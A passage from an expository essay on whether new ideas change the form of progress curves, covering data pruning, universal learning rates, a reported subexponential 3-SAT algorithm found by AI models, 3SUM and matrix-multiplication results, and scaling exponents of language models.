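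Work from 2026 did not restore the shortcut for noisy parity. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (June 2026) adds evidence that the problem stays hard even when the noise rate shrinks as n grows. It derives this from the assumed hardness of certain decoding problems. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (August 2026) still assumed that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for constant noise, and cryptographers build encryption on the same assumption. The proof for statistical-query learners rules out any future method restricted to averages, but no proof so far rules out a fast algorithm for noisy parity that uses the examples in some other way.

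### Discarding training data

Choosing examples can also help when all the data is already labelled. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) studied data pruning, discarding part of a dataset before training on the rest. They were motivated by the inefficiency of power-law scaling, under which cutting error from 3 to 2 per cent can take ten times as much data.

In Sorscher and colleagues' theoretical model, a simple linear classifier (the "teacher") labels random inputs, and a "student" of the same type learns from them. Examples count as harder the closer they are to the teacher's dividing line. When examples are chosen at random, the student's error falls as 1/n, where n is the number of examples. If the student trains only on the hardest examples, and these are a fixed fraction of the collection, its error falls exponentially at first and then returns to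 1/n. The error keeps falling exponentially only if that fraction shrinks as the collection grows. Sorscher and colleagues explain this by the information in each example, which tends to zero for random data but stays at about 1 nat (1.4 bits) under the best pruning schedule.

The exponential curve plots error against the number of examples kept after pruning, not the number collected. In the threshold problem, if you had a million random labelled points, only the closest one on each side of w would matter, and someone who knew which two those were could discard the rest without loss. Error would be very low for a training set of two, but finding those two would still have taken a million labelled points. Pruning saves training compute, but it can reduce labelling costs only if the method for ranking examples doesn't need labels. Sorscher and colleagues developed such a method, which sorts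 images into clusters and treats those far from every cluster's centre as hard.

The ranking also has to be very good. When the model ranks examples by a classifier at an angle of 10 degrees to the teacher, keeping less than 24 per cent of a large dataset brings no further benefit, and the curve goes back to a power law. At 20 degrees the limit is 46 per cent. If the initial dataset is small, keeping the easy examples works better.

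Experiments supported much of this. Sorscher and colleagues trained ResNets, a common type of image-recognition network, on three standard image collections (SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet). On all three, error fell faster than a power law when they pruned larger datasets more aggressively. They call these results signatures of exponential scaling, a fair description because measurements over a limited range cannot establish an exponential. On SVHN they also reproduced the effect of a poor ranking. Error followed a power law again when the scores came from a network trained for only 4 passes through the data, but not when it had trained for 40. On ImageNet, most existing ranking methods did badly, and the best could discard about 20 per cent of the images without loss, a useful saving but far from the theoretical curve.

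A year later Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, proved that a large family of pruning methods fails when too much data is discarded. These methods score every example and keep the highest-scoring fraction. If the score favours examples that a trained model gets badly wrong, the method can mislead the next model. In a region where 90 per cent of examples are labelled 1, the trained model predicts 1, so the 10 per cent labelled 0 score highest. A strict enough cut keeps only those, and the next model learns to predict 0 there. In an experiment with a simple classifier, Ayed and Hayou kept 20 per cent of the data and found that the predominant labels in two corners of the input space had swapped.

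Ayed and Hayou prove that if the score depends on the label, both labels can occur for the same input, and the models are flexible enough, then keeping less than a certain fraction of the data leaves an error that no amount of data removes. Random pruning has no such problem. The theorem doesn't contradict the exponential curve, because in Sorscher and colleagues' model the teacher fixes every label, so the same input can't have two. As with binary search and Gaussian elimination, the improvement is largest where the labels are free of noise. Ayed and Hayou also prove that for practically any score, whether or not it uses labels, one can construct a data source on which heavy pruning does worse than random pruning. Their remedy is to spend part of the budget, 10 per cent in their experiment, on randomly chosen rejects and give those extra weight. This removes the lasting error, but they do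 not claim that it always beats random pruning or the power law.

Later work describes the gains more cautiously. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025), a survey, reports that well-chosen data can improve the learning curve's exponent, a smaller change than giving the curve a new form. On CIFAR-10, it finds that the best selection method changes as the share of data kept falls from 30 to 5 per cent. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) derives exact error curves for several ways of curating data, including with an imperfect selector, and works out when a small selected dataset beats the full one.

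### The best possible curve for a class of problems

All of these comparisons set one method against another. In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) asked how well the best possible method could do. They take a class of yes-or-no rules, such as all thresholds on a line, and assume that one rule in it (or a limit of such rules) labels the data perfectly. They prove that, except for a few trivial classes, the best achievable learning curve is always one of three types: exponential, e^(−n); 1/n, which they call linear; or arbitrarily slow, with no guaranteed rate.

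When a learner chooses from a finite list of rules, its error falls exponentially with the number of examples. A rule that is wrong on at least a fraction ε of cases agrees with n random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. If there are N rules, the probability that any such bad rule agrees with all n examples is at most N(1 − ε)^n. If the rules are thresholds that can lie anywhere on the line, the error falls no faster than 1/n. If the learner must consider all possible rules, the error can fall arbitrarily slowly.

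Some infinite classes can also be learned quickly. If thresholds must be whole numbers, for example, the best curve is exponential. Bousquet and colleagues separate the types using infinite trees, which can be pictured as a game. An opponent names a point, the learner predicts its label, and the opponent declares the prediction wrong, which is allowed only if some rule in the class still fits every label declared so far. On the continuous line, the opponent can always name a point in the middle of the remaining interval, so the game never has to end. With whole numbers from 1 upwards, the learner can predict 0 until its first mistake, after which only finitely many thresholds remain and the learner can bring the game to an end. Exponential curves are possible exactly when the opponent cannot keep the game going for ever. In a harder version, the opponent names ever larger groups of points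 and must be able to give them any pattern of labels. The classes in which the opponent can keep this version going for ever are the arbitrarily slow ones.

The theorem makes the restrictive assumptions that examples are independent random draws from one fixed source, labels contain no noise, and computing time is unlimited. The constants may also depend on the source. In the whole-number case, suppose the two numbers on either side of the threshold each make up 1 per cent of the data. After 1,000 examples, the chance that either is missing is below 1 in 10,000. If each makes up one in a million, 1,000 examples will almost certainly include neither. Both curves eventually fall exponentially, but the theorem does not specify when the fast decline begins. The older PAC theory ("probably approximately correct") instead requires one guarantee that covers every source at once, and the rate for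 a learnable class is then 1/n.

With noise the list changes. Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, allow any data source at all and measure how far the learner's error is above that of the best rule in the class. They find four types of best curve:

| Class of rules | Best curve without noise | Best curve with noise |
|---|---|---|
| A finite list | e^(−n) | e^(−n) |
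| Whole-number thresholds | e^(−n) | Just short of e^(−n) |
| Thresholds anywhere on the line | 1/n | Slightly faster than 1/√n |
| All rules | Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow |

These short lists of possible rates apply to yes-or-no problems. When the task is to predict a number, scored by the size of the error, infinitely many rates are possible, according to earlier work cited in *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with $Q$-Aggregation* (2026).

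A poor method may not achieve the best possible curve. The usual recipe in machine learning is to choose a rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. Hanneke and Xu (2024), in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, show that without noise this recipe has four possible rates: the three that are possible for the best learners, plus log(n)/n. Bousquet and colleagues give classes in which an exponential curve is achievable, yet some learners that follow the recipe are arbitrarily slow. In such a class, a better algorithm can change the form of the curve using the same random data and labels. Once the curve is exponential, no further idea can improve its form without changing the terms of the problem.

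### Limits on methods nobody has invented

A lower bound of this kind holds for every learning algorithm, including those that nobody has thought of. In the threshold problem, for example, suppose the learner must always come within one millionth of w and learns about w only from the labels. Two thresholds more than two millionths apart then need different final guesses, and about 500,000 such thresholds fit between 0 and 1. Since 18 yes-or-no labels have at most 2^18, or 262,144, possible outcomes, every method needs at least 19 labels. A binary search that ends by guessing the middle of the last interval needs exactly 19.

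A forecaster who had only the 1/n curve for random labels would have missed binary search. Yet mathematics can describe the curves before and after that idea, and it also sets a limit on all later ideas without anyone having to foresee them. The strongest conclusion, that intelligence cannot be modelled mathematically, needed a fifth premise, roughly that if nobody can extrapolate a thing's growth, nobody can model it. This example shows that the premise is false as a general principle. Somebody could still hold that intelligence in particular resists modelling, but they would need a reason other than the existence of breakthroughs.

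These limits hold only under their assumptions about what information the learner can get. The 1/n bound for thresholds assumes random examples, and an active learner can beat it by choosing its examples. Bousquet and colleagues report that every class of finite VC dimension has an active learner whose error eventually falls faster than 1/n on any noise-free source. The exponential bound for parity assumes that the learner sees only averages over examples, and Gaussian elimination avoids it by using individual examples. A single question could even replace the 19 labels if somebody who knew w could state it. A forecaster who relies on a lower bound is also assuming that researchers will not find another kind of data or question, and in AI they have often found one.

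*Turing-Universal Learners with Optimal Scaling Laws* (Nakkiran, 2021) describes a single algorithm that can eventually match even learning methods nobody has discovered yet. Given n examples, it lists the first log n computer programs in alphabetical order and runs each one on 99 per cent of the data, with a time limit. It then tests their predictions on the remaining 1 per cent and keeps the most accurate program. If any program within the time limit has an error that falls as n^(−α), with α below ½, this algorithm's error eventually falls at least as fast.

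"Eventually" here means at impractically large n. The algorithm tries only programs up to about log log n bits long. It would not reach even a 100-bit program, which is far too short for any serious learning method, until n had more than 10²⁹ digits. Nakkiran concludes that optimal asymptotic rates are easy to obtain, and asks how else to measure progress in learning algorithms.

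## Algorithms whose running time changed form

Nakkiran's universal learner matches the best possible learning rates only at impractically large input sizes. Results about computing time often have the same weakness. One of these results is the clearest recent example of a breakthrough that changed a curve's form.

An algorithm's running time is the number of steps it takes on the hardest input of size n, as a function of n. Computer scientists usually leave out constant factors, so an algorithm runs in O(n²) time if, for all large n, it takes at most some fixed multiple of n² steps, whether that multiple is two or a trillion. Doubling the size of the input makes an n² algorithm take four times as long, whereas adding a single item makes a 2^n algorithm take twice as long.

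### From a falling base to a new form

A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions, called clauses, each containing three variables or their negations, such as "x₁ or not x₄ or x₇". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to all n variables satisfies every clause. Trying all assignments takes 2^n steps. In 1999 Uwe Schöning showed that a random walk takes about (4/3)^n. The walk starts from a random assignment, repeatedly picks an unsatisfied clause and flips one of its three variables, and starts again if it has not found a satisfying assignment after 3n flips. By 2011 Timon Hertli had brought the bound below 1.308^n with another method, and *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, a page in a catalogue of open problems, gives 1.307032^n as the record in August 2026. For 100 variables, trying all assignments takes about 10³⁰ steps, while Schöning's bound is about 3 ×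 10¹² and the 2026 record about 4 × 10¹¹.

All these bounds have the form c^n, which equals 2^(δn) with δ = log₂ c. In 27 years δ fell from 0.415 to 0.386, and it hardly moved after 2011. Many researchers believed that it could never reach zero. Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced this belief in 1999 as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It holds that for some fixed δ > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(δn) steps.

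On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had found an algorithm that runs in $2^{o(n)}$ time, which refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) appeared the next day. An internal Claude model had found the core of the paper's algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Both companies produced proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

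The symbol o(n) stands for any function that becomes negligible next to n as n grows, such as √n or n/log n. Apart from a polynomial factor, OpenAI's bound is

2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n)))

so the exponent per variable, which used to be the constant δ, now shrinks towards zero as formulas get longer.

Nobody could have reached this bound by extending the record of falling bases. Extrapolating c gives another value of c, perhaps 1.306 or 1.29, and for any c above 1 the new running time is smaller than c^n once n is large enough. If c fell to 1, c^n would equal 1 and only the polynomial factor would remain. That would mean P = NP, a much stronger result that nobody has proved. The new algorithms have running times between exponential and polynomial, which no value of c can produce.

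However, a base that kept falling towards 1 would have refuted the hypothesis itself. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT $\neq$ W[1]* (2026) explains that, under the hypothesis's original wording, a separate algorithm with running time 2^(δn) for every δ > 0 would be enough to refute it. The record base had stayed near 1.307 for fifteen years, which gave no reason to expect such a fall.

The new algorithm contains a falling sequence of this kind. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes how it turns a formula into a network of K nodes in which every pair of nodes shares a string of bits. Trying every setting of S shared bits takes 2^S steps, and the algorithm reduces this to 2^(eS) for some fraction e. It arranges the nodes in a square grid, splits the calculation into pieces that can be evaluated quickly either by rows or by columns,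 merges the nodes in each row or column, and repeats the process on the smaller network. Each extra level of this recursion multiplies e by about 0.71 but at least squares the number of nodes. Two levels therefore halve e and quadruple log K, so e falls only as 1/√(log K). With a fixed number of levels the running time still has the form c^n, but it becomes subexponential because longer formulas allow more levels.

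### Where the new curve crosses the old one

The crossover point is the input size at which a new algorithm starts to beat an old one. We can estimate it roughly here by setting the constant hidden in OpenAI's bound to 1 and finding where log log n / √(log n) drops below the old record's 0.386. With base-2 logarithms, the value is 0.75 at n = 2^64 and 0.5 at n = 2^256. It drops below 0.386 at about 2^560 variables, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

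The actual constants are much worse. Majdoddin estimates that, on general 3-SAT, Anthropic's algorithm overtakes the best earlier one at about 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables, a number with some 660 billion digits. Improvements to the construction lower this crossover to 2^(8.6 × 10⁹). The most favourable case in the paper is counting the solutions of formulas with as many clauses as variables, where the crossover drops from 2^33858 clauses to about 2^420. These figures leave out the smaller terms of the bound, so the true crossovers are higher. Majdoddin also proves, within the same approximation, that no algorithm built on the same kind of grid can beat the best earlier one on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, however good its constants.

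OpenAI's algorithm is no more usable. Szeider worked out from the algorithm's parameters, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that even the faster of its two versions tries all assignments whenever a formula has fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. It is therefore slower than Schöning's 1999 random walk on any formula that fits in a computer's memory.

People who need to solve such formulas use other methods. According to MIT's lecture notes *SAT Algorithms* (2020), satisfiability is often easy in practice, though some instances still push solvers into exponential time. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the new algorithm will never beat conflict-driven clause learning, the technique in standard solvers. So 3-SAT is a strict example of the argument's second premise, that some insights change a curve's functional form, but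 the new algorithm would not have made a forecast of solver speeds from the month before any less accurate.

### Two exponents that barely moved

Earlier in October 2026, two other long-standing running times fell. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and a textbook method does this in about n² steps. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two nodes of an n-node network, which had taken about n³ steps. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995 for whole-number inputs, using an algorithm that Claude discovered. Both curves are still power laws, so in the terms used here only a parameter changed.

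If we ignore constants, the saving on 3SUM is a factor of n^0.0008. For a billion numbers that is 1.017, or less than 2 per cent. For shortest paths among a million nodes the factor is n^0.0005, or 1.007, which saves less than 1 per cent. Constants cannot really be ignored with margins this thin. If the old method takes a·n^p steps and the new one b·n^q, with q smaller than p, they cross at

n* = (b/a)^(1/(p − q))

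For 3SUM, 1/(p − q) is 1,250. If the new algorithm's constant is just twice the old one's, the crossover is therefore at 2^1250, or about 10³⁷⁶, numbers. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the hidden constants "enormous", but they expect better exponents to follow.

The textbook method is also a weak baseline for shortest paths. The fastest earlier algorithm left the exponent at 3 but divided the running time by a factor that grows roughly as 2^(√(log n)). If the constant in that exponent is 1, the factor is about 22 at a million nodes, and the newer algorithm's saving of n^0.0005 exceeds it only when n passes 2^4,000,000. The older improvement, which theorists regarded as too small to count against the conjectured limit, would save far more time on any network that exists.

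The new result is theoretically valuable because it applies to many problems. Both 3SUM and shortest paths reduce to computing selected entries in the product of two long, thin matrices. Computing these entries one at a time repeats a lot of work, while computing the whole product produces many unneeded entries. Claude's algorithm uses a recursive multiplication method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, based on an identity from 1981, but skips every branch that doesn't contribute to a selected entry. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried the same approach with other identities and failed. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026) soon gave a shorter argument with weaker exponents.

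Researchers had spent years proving that many other problems were as hard as these two, by showing how a fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for another. Those proofs now yield faster algorithms for problems such as comparing two labelled trees or finding the radius of a network. The new algorithm therefore counts as an insight in Yudkowsky's sense, even though the running time for each problem falls by very little.

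### How often running times change form

Individual cases don't show how often such changes happen. Sherry and Thompson (2021) studied this in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* by collecting algorithms from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. They sorted these into 113 families of exact algorithms, one family per problem, with an average of about eight algorithms each. For each family, they calculated the average yearly improvement in the best running time since the first algorithm and compared it with the improvement in computer hardware.

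Just under half of the families had improved little or not at all. At the other end, 14 per cent had improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year, typically because the first algorithm took exponential time and a later one took polynomial time. Results for the rest depended heavily on the size of the problem:

| Input size | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
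|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 6 per cent | 18 per cent |
| A million | 15 per cent | 30 per cent |
| A billion | 28 per cent | 43 per cent |

So about one family in seven went through a dramatic change of form at some point in its history. If the typical family has a history of fifty years, that is a chance of roughly 0.3 per cent in any one year. Yearly averages make progress look steadier than it was, since a family with one large jump and decades without improvement gets a single smooth rate. The comparison rests mainly on formulas for running time, so an algorithm with enormous constant factors can count as a large improvement even if it has no practical use. Textbook problems are probably not typical, because they attracted the most work.

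### Limits that nobody had proved

Like the lower bounds for learning in the previous section, the Exponential Time Hypothesis ruled out algorithms that nobody had invented, but those bounds had been proved and the hypothesis had not. Gasarch wrote down his reasons for believing it about two years before it was disproved, and published them unchanged in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). His reasons were that many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms, and that he himself thought none existed. He gave the same reasons for 3SUM and shortest paths. For P ≠ NP he also argued that a fast algorithm for satisfiability would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, and he regretted having no comparable argument for the other three conjectures.

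Predicting future failures from past ones is also extrapolation, but the fitted curve is a flat line. It has the weakness described in the argument's third premise. Decades of failure are evidence about the methods people tried, and the 3SUM algorithm came from a variation they had not tried. Still, a large body of work relied on these conjectures. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) refers to hundreds if not thousands of lower bounds that depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Those bounds have lost that support, though Fortnow points out that they may still be true.

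There had been some warning for 3SUM. Researchers had proved that about n² comparisons are necessary if each involves only three of the numbers, but later work showed that little more than n are enough if each may involve six. There had been no such warning for satisfiability, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams suggested that refuting its hypotheses might take other techniques. Other techniques refuted those hypotheses within the month.

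Theorists have already proposed replacements. Brunner and colleagues fall back on a conjecture from 1990, which they show is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) time for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms are far slower than that. They also give no faster algorithm for the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. For 3SUM, Gasarch proposes n^1.5 as the next limit, "at least until AI gives" an algorithm with a slightly lower exponent.

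The best exponent for multiplying two n × n matrices was 2.37117 in August 2026, and OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October. In *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Gasarch recalls that he would have taken a few weeks without further progress as a sign that 2.25 might be optimal, and that a proof had never occurred to him. In November OpenAI proved that any circuit that multiplies matrices by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing their entries needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. A forecaster can now rule out a lower exponent for every such circuit, including those nobody has designed, which a few weeks without progress could not have justified. The proof does not cover circuits that work on individual bits. Most experts expect the same limit to hold there but think a proof will take a long time, while Gasarch suggests waiting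 35 days.

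## Did new methods change how language models scale?

Nobody has proved a limit for language models like the one OpenAI proved for matrix multiplication. Researchers instead train models of several sizes, measure each one's loss (how badly it predicts the next token of unseen text) and fit a curve. Some of the loss is irreducible, because no model can predict text perfectly. The rest falls roughly as a power law in training compute.

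### An efficiency gain that nobody could account for

*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated the combined effect of better methods by fitting an equation to published results for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. In the equation, loss depends on model size, training data and year, with the year standing for everything that size and data leave out. On this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months (with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14), a reduction of about 22,000-fold over the period.

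An equation of this kind relates the gain to the date, not to particular inventions. The data also could not show what sort of gain it was, because equations that treated the exponents differently fit about equally well. The main equation, with fixed exponents, explained about 91 per cent of the variation in results held back for testing, and the variants explained 88 to 91 per cent.

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain by ablation, which means removing one innovation at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. They tested a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, with only 3.6 million weights.

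| Component | Change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function, the non-linear step in each layer | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Position encoding, which represents word order | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44 |
| Normalisation, which keeps internal signals at a steady size | After each block to before it | 1.87 |
| Optimiser, the rule for adjusting the weights | SGD to AdamW | 1.67 |

Different schedules for the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) made a difference of less than 5 per cent.

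The combined gain from these changes is smaller than the product of their separate gains. When the researchers reverted the activation function, position encoding, normalisation and schedule together, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, compared with the 3.55 they would expect from the separate results. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it may run worse than it did in a Model T. Reverting to the architecture that preceded the transformer reduced efficiency by a factor of 7.9, against an expected 21.7. Other research suggests factors of about 2, 3 and 1.6 for three improvements that the researchers did not test. Including those brings the total to about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

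Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill's argument that the estimate of 22,000 could be about ten times too high, because newer models also tended to use more compute and the two effects are hard to separate. That would still leave a factor of 29. Their own explanation is that some innovations save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

### Transformers against LSTMs

Before 2017, the leading language models were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size, so any information used later has to fit into that memory. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to compare each token directly with the earlier ones.

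Gundlach and colleagues trained three families of models on the same web text: LSTMs, modern transformers, and "retro" transformers with the four older components. The transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million weights, and the LSTMs had 1.6 million to 20.5 million. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, the researchers fitted a power law to each family's best results. The last column below follows from the exponents.

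| Family | Exponent | Increase in compute that halves the remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | about 31,000-fold |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 | about 2,400-fold |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | about 1,700-fold |

An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to get within 3.4 of the irreducible loss, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. Under the earlier formula for f(C), exponents of 0.067 and 0.093 give a gain that grows as C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The extrapolated gain is about 77-fold for 2017 budgets. For a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations, the move from LSTMs to early transformers gives a 352-fold gain.

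Multiplying this by 3.7 for a better division of the training budget and by 2.6 for everything else they include gives about 3,400. The first two factors make up 88 per cent of that total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. Better data, tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens) or errors in the exponents could account for the remaining factor of 6.5.

The estimated total gain of 3,400 depends on extrapolating far beyond the experiment. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the largest transformer tested used about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, and the 2023 budget is about 65,000 times that. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter gives a total gain anywhere from 485 to about 36,000, even when the curves are made to match the measured losses at 10¹⁶ operations. The two large transitions still account for most of the gain in these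 scenarios, so that finding is more secure than the estimate of the total.

Poor tuning might also exaggerate the gap. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs, though they did check that LSTMs with two layers do worse than those with one. But Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that transformers have the better exponent for model size because they exploit long contexts, and Droppo and Elibol found steeper scaling for transformers in speech a year later. Gundlach's team trained on stretches of only 128 tokens, which gave the transformers little opportunity to use long contexts. The experiment may therefore understate their advantage.

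Modern and retro transformers scale in almost the same way, and so do transformers trained with AdamW and those trained with the older SGD. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that most of the later changes save about the same fraction of compute at any scale.

### Dividing the budget between model and data

The other large transition was the move from Kaplan's recipe for dividing compute to Chinchilla's, which involved no new architecture. The Chinchilla study fitted this equation, where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens:

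loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Kaplan's recipe puts most additional compute into model size, with N growing as C^0.73 and D only as C^0.27. In the equation, the model-size term then falls as C^(−0.25) and the data term as C^(−0.08). The data term therefore comes to dominate, and further increases in size help less than they should. Chinchilla's recipe makes both terms fall as C^(−0.15).

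Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the resulting gain, which gives these values:

| Compute under Kaplan's recipe | Gain from switching |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.6 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²² | 3.4 |
| 10²⁵ | 46 |

The two recipes nearly agree within the range that Kaplan's team tested, so the difference was hard to see in small experiments. Later researchers traced the team's error to the small size of its models, the weights it had left out of its count, and a warm-up period at the start of training that was the same length for every model.

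With enough compute, the older recipe behaves like a power law with about half the exponent of the newer one, and the gain from using the newer recipe grows as C^0.51. At lower compute, no single exponent describes the older recipe. *Algorithmic progress in language models* separately estimated a two- to fourfold saving for the largest models of its time, which agrees with the table. For many historical models, it is unclear which recipe the developers followed, so the share of past progress that came from switching to the newer recipe is uncertain.

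### Progress against a chosen reference

Mixture-of-experts models are transformers that activate only part of the network for each token, whereas "dense" transformers use all of it. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts models whose training budgets grow about fourfold a year, as the budgets of notable models have. These models become 63 per cent more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but they are always twice as efficient as dense transformers, so yearly progress measured against dense transformers is zero.

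Both measurements are correct, since the growth against LSTMs comes entirely from using more compute. Part of what looks like a steady supply of new ideas may therefore be one idea from 2017 whose benefit grows each year. Gundlach and colleagues point out that exponential progress against a fixed old method could be certain even with no assurance of any improvement on current models.

The figure of zero depends on their assumption that mixture of experts always doubles efficiency. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain over dense transformers grows with compute. The gain is 7-fold at 10²² operations in one study and 20-fold at 10²⁰ in the other, so the estimates of its size are far apart. If the gain does grow with compute, the imaginary series would also show yearly progress against dense transformers, again without a new idea.

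### Why exponents might depend on the text

Gundlach's result for LSTMs goes against older evidence. Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Bansal and colleagues (2022) found that changing the architecture had little effect on exponents, and several theories trace exponents to the data. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on one of these theories, the "quantization model" of Michaud and colleagues. Like the earlier explanation of power-law learning curves, the quantization model relies on a long tail of rare cases. Here the cases are separate language tasks, each of which a model has either learned or not. The k-th most common task occurs with frequency proportional to k^(−(1+α)).

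A model that has learned the n most common tasks still fails on the rest, whose combined frequency is proportional to n^(−α). The exponent α depends on how often each task appears in the text. If every task takes up the same number of weights, n is proportional to model size N, and the avoidable loss falls as N^(−α). An architecture that needs half as many weights per task learns twice as many tasks at every size, which multiplies the avoidable loss by 2^(−α) but does not change α. Merrill and colleagues reach the same conclusion for an architecture that can express a larger share of the tasks.

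The exponent α relies on the assumption that every task takes up the same number of weights. If the k-th task instead takes up weights in proportion to k^γ, the first n tasks need about n^(1+γ) weights, and the exponent becomes α/(1+γ). An architecture with a smaller γ, where the gap in weights between rare and common tasks is smaller, would have a steeper curve. LSTMs could have a larger γ if rarer patterns tend to depend on longer stretches of text, though this is speculation.

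The data clearly matters as well. The Chinchilla study's exponent for compute was 0.154 and Gundlach's was 0.093. Both used the same general architecture, but their text and tokenisers differed. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the error takes about 90 times more compute under the Chinchilla equation, whereas Gundlach's exponent implies 1,700 times. This difference is larger than the one between LSTMs and transformers, so exponents from studies with different data are weak evidence of which method is better.

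### New architectures and optimisers

Merrill and colleagues tested their prediction on a hybrid that replaces three of every four attention layers in a transformer with a modern recurrent layer, a faster relative of the LSTM. They trained transformers and hybrids at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion weights, and measured each model at five amounts of data. The fitted exponent for data was 0.213 for the transformer and 0.219 for the hybrid. The exponent for model size was 0.252 for the transformer and 0.226 for the hybrid. The estimates were too uncertain to show whether either exponent differed between the two architectures.

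They then set every exponent to 0.22 and found that the hybrid's data term was 12 per cent smaller. With that exponent, the hybrid needs about 1.8 times fewer tokens to reduce the data term to a given level. This is good evidence that the hybrid is more efficient, but weaker evidence that the exponents are equal, since the second fit assumed they were.

Comparisons of optimisers show how easily a fitted curve can mislead. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) fitted separate equations to AdamW and Muon, a newer optimiser. The equations had different exponents and predicted that Muon would fall behind AdamW at 7 billion weights. But *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues, 2026) found that separate fits are unstable. A larger exponent with a larger coefficient gives almost the same curve over the measured range, so leaving out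 a single training run can change the fitted exponent and coefficient substantially. For AdamW, one coefficient was 4,966 with a standard deviation of 4,612.

Volkova and colleagues instead gave all optimisers the same exponents and let each have its own multipliers for model size and data. This more than halved their error in predicting the loss of a 1.5-billion-weight model from smaller ones. They estimate that one token under Muon is worth 1.4 or 2.1 tokens under AdamW, depending on the model family. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) likewise found nearly identical exponents of about 0.05 for AdamW, Muon and a variant of Muon. The two Muon methods gave compute savings of 1.55-fold and 2.01-fold over AdamW.

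Other results from 2026 point towards changes in the exponent:

- Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, gave an optimiser a memory of past adjustments that lengthens during training. Its advantage over AdamW grew with scale in models of up to 2.6 billion weights and reached about 40 per cent, while Muon's advantage shrank.
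- Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, raised the exponent from 0.12 to 0.31 by changing the optimiser, but in a simplified model that trains only its last layer. They leave open whether this carries over to large language models.
- *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports an increase from about 0.35 to 0.5 after a change in how a network's settings depend on its width. The networks had only two or four layers and read 50 tokens at a time.

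The best evidence for a change in scaling within transformers comes from Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They started training with a shallower network and copied its middle layers partway through to make it deeper. They also added a step between groups of layers that rescales the internal signal and mixes an earlier one back in. Together, these changes reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.30 at 10¹⁸ operations and 1.55 at 10²⁰. The added step alone reduced it by a factor of 1.12 at the smaller scale and 1.25 at the larger. For a deeper standard transformer, the factor stayed at about 1.08.

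Chen and colleagues then tested the fitted curve on a model with 7.4 billion weights, trained with eight times more compute than any run in the fit. Its loss was slightly lower than the curve predicted. When they trained the altered architecture with settings tuned for the standard one, the improvement in the exponent disappeared, which is a reason earlier studies might have missed such effects.

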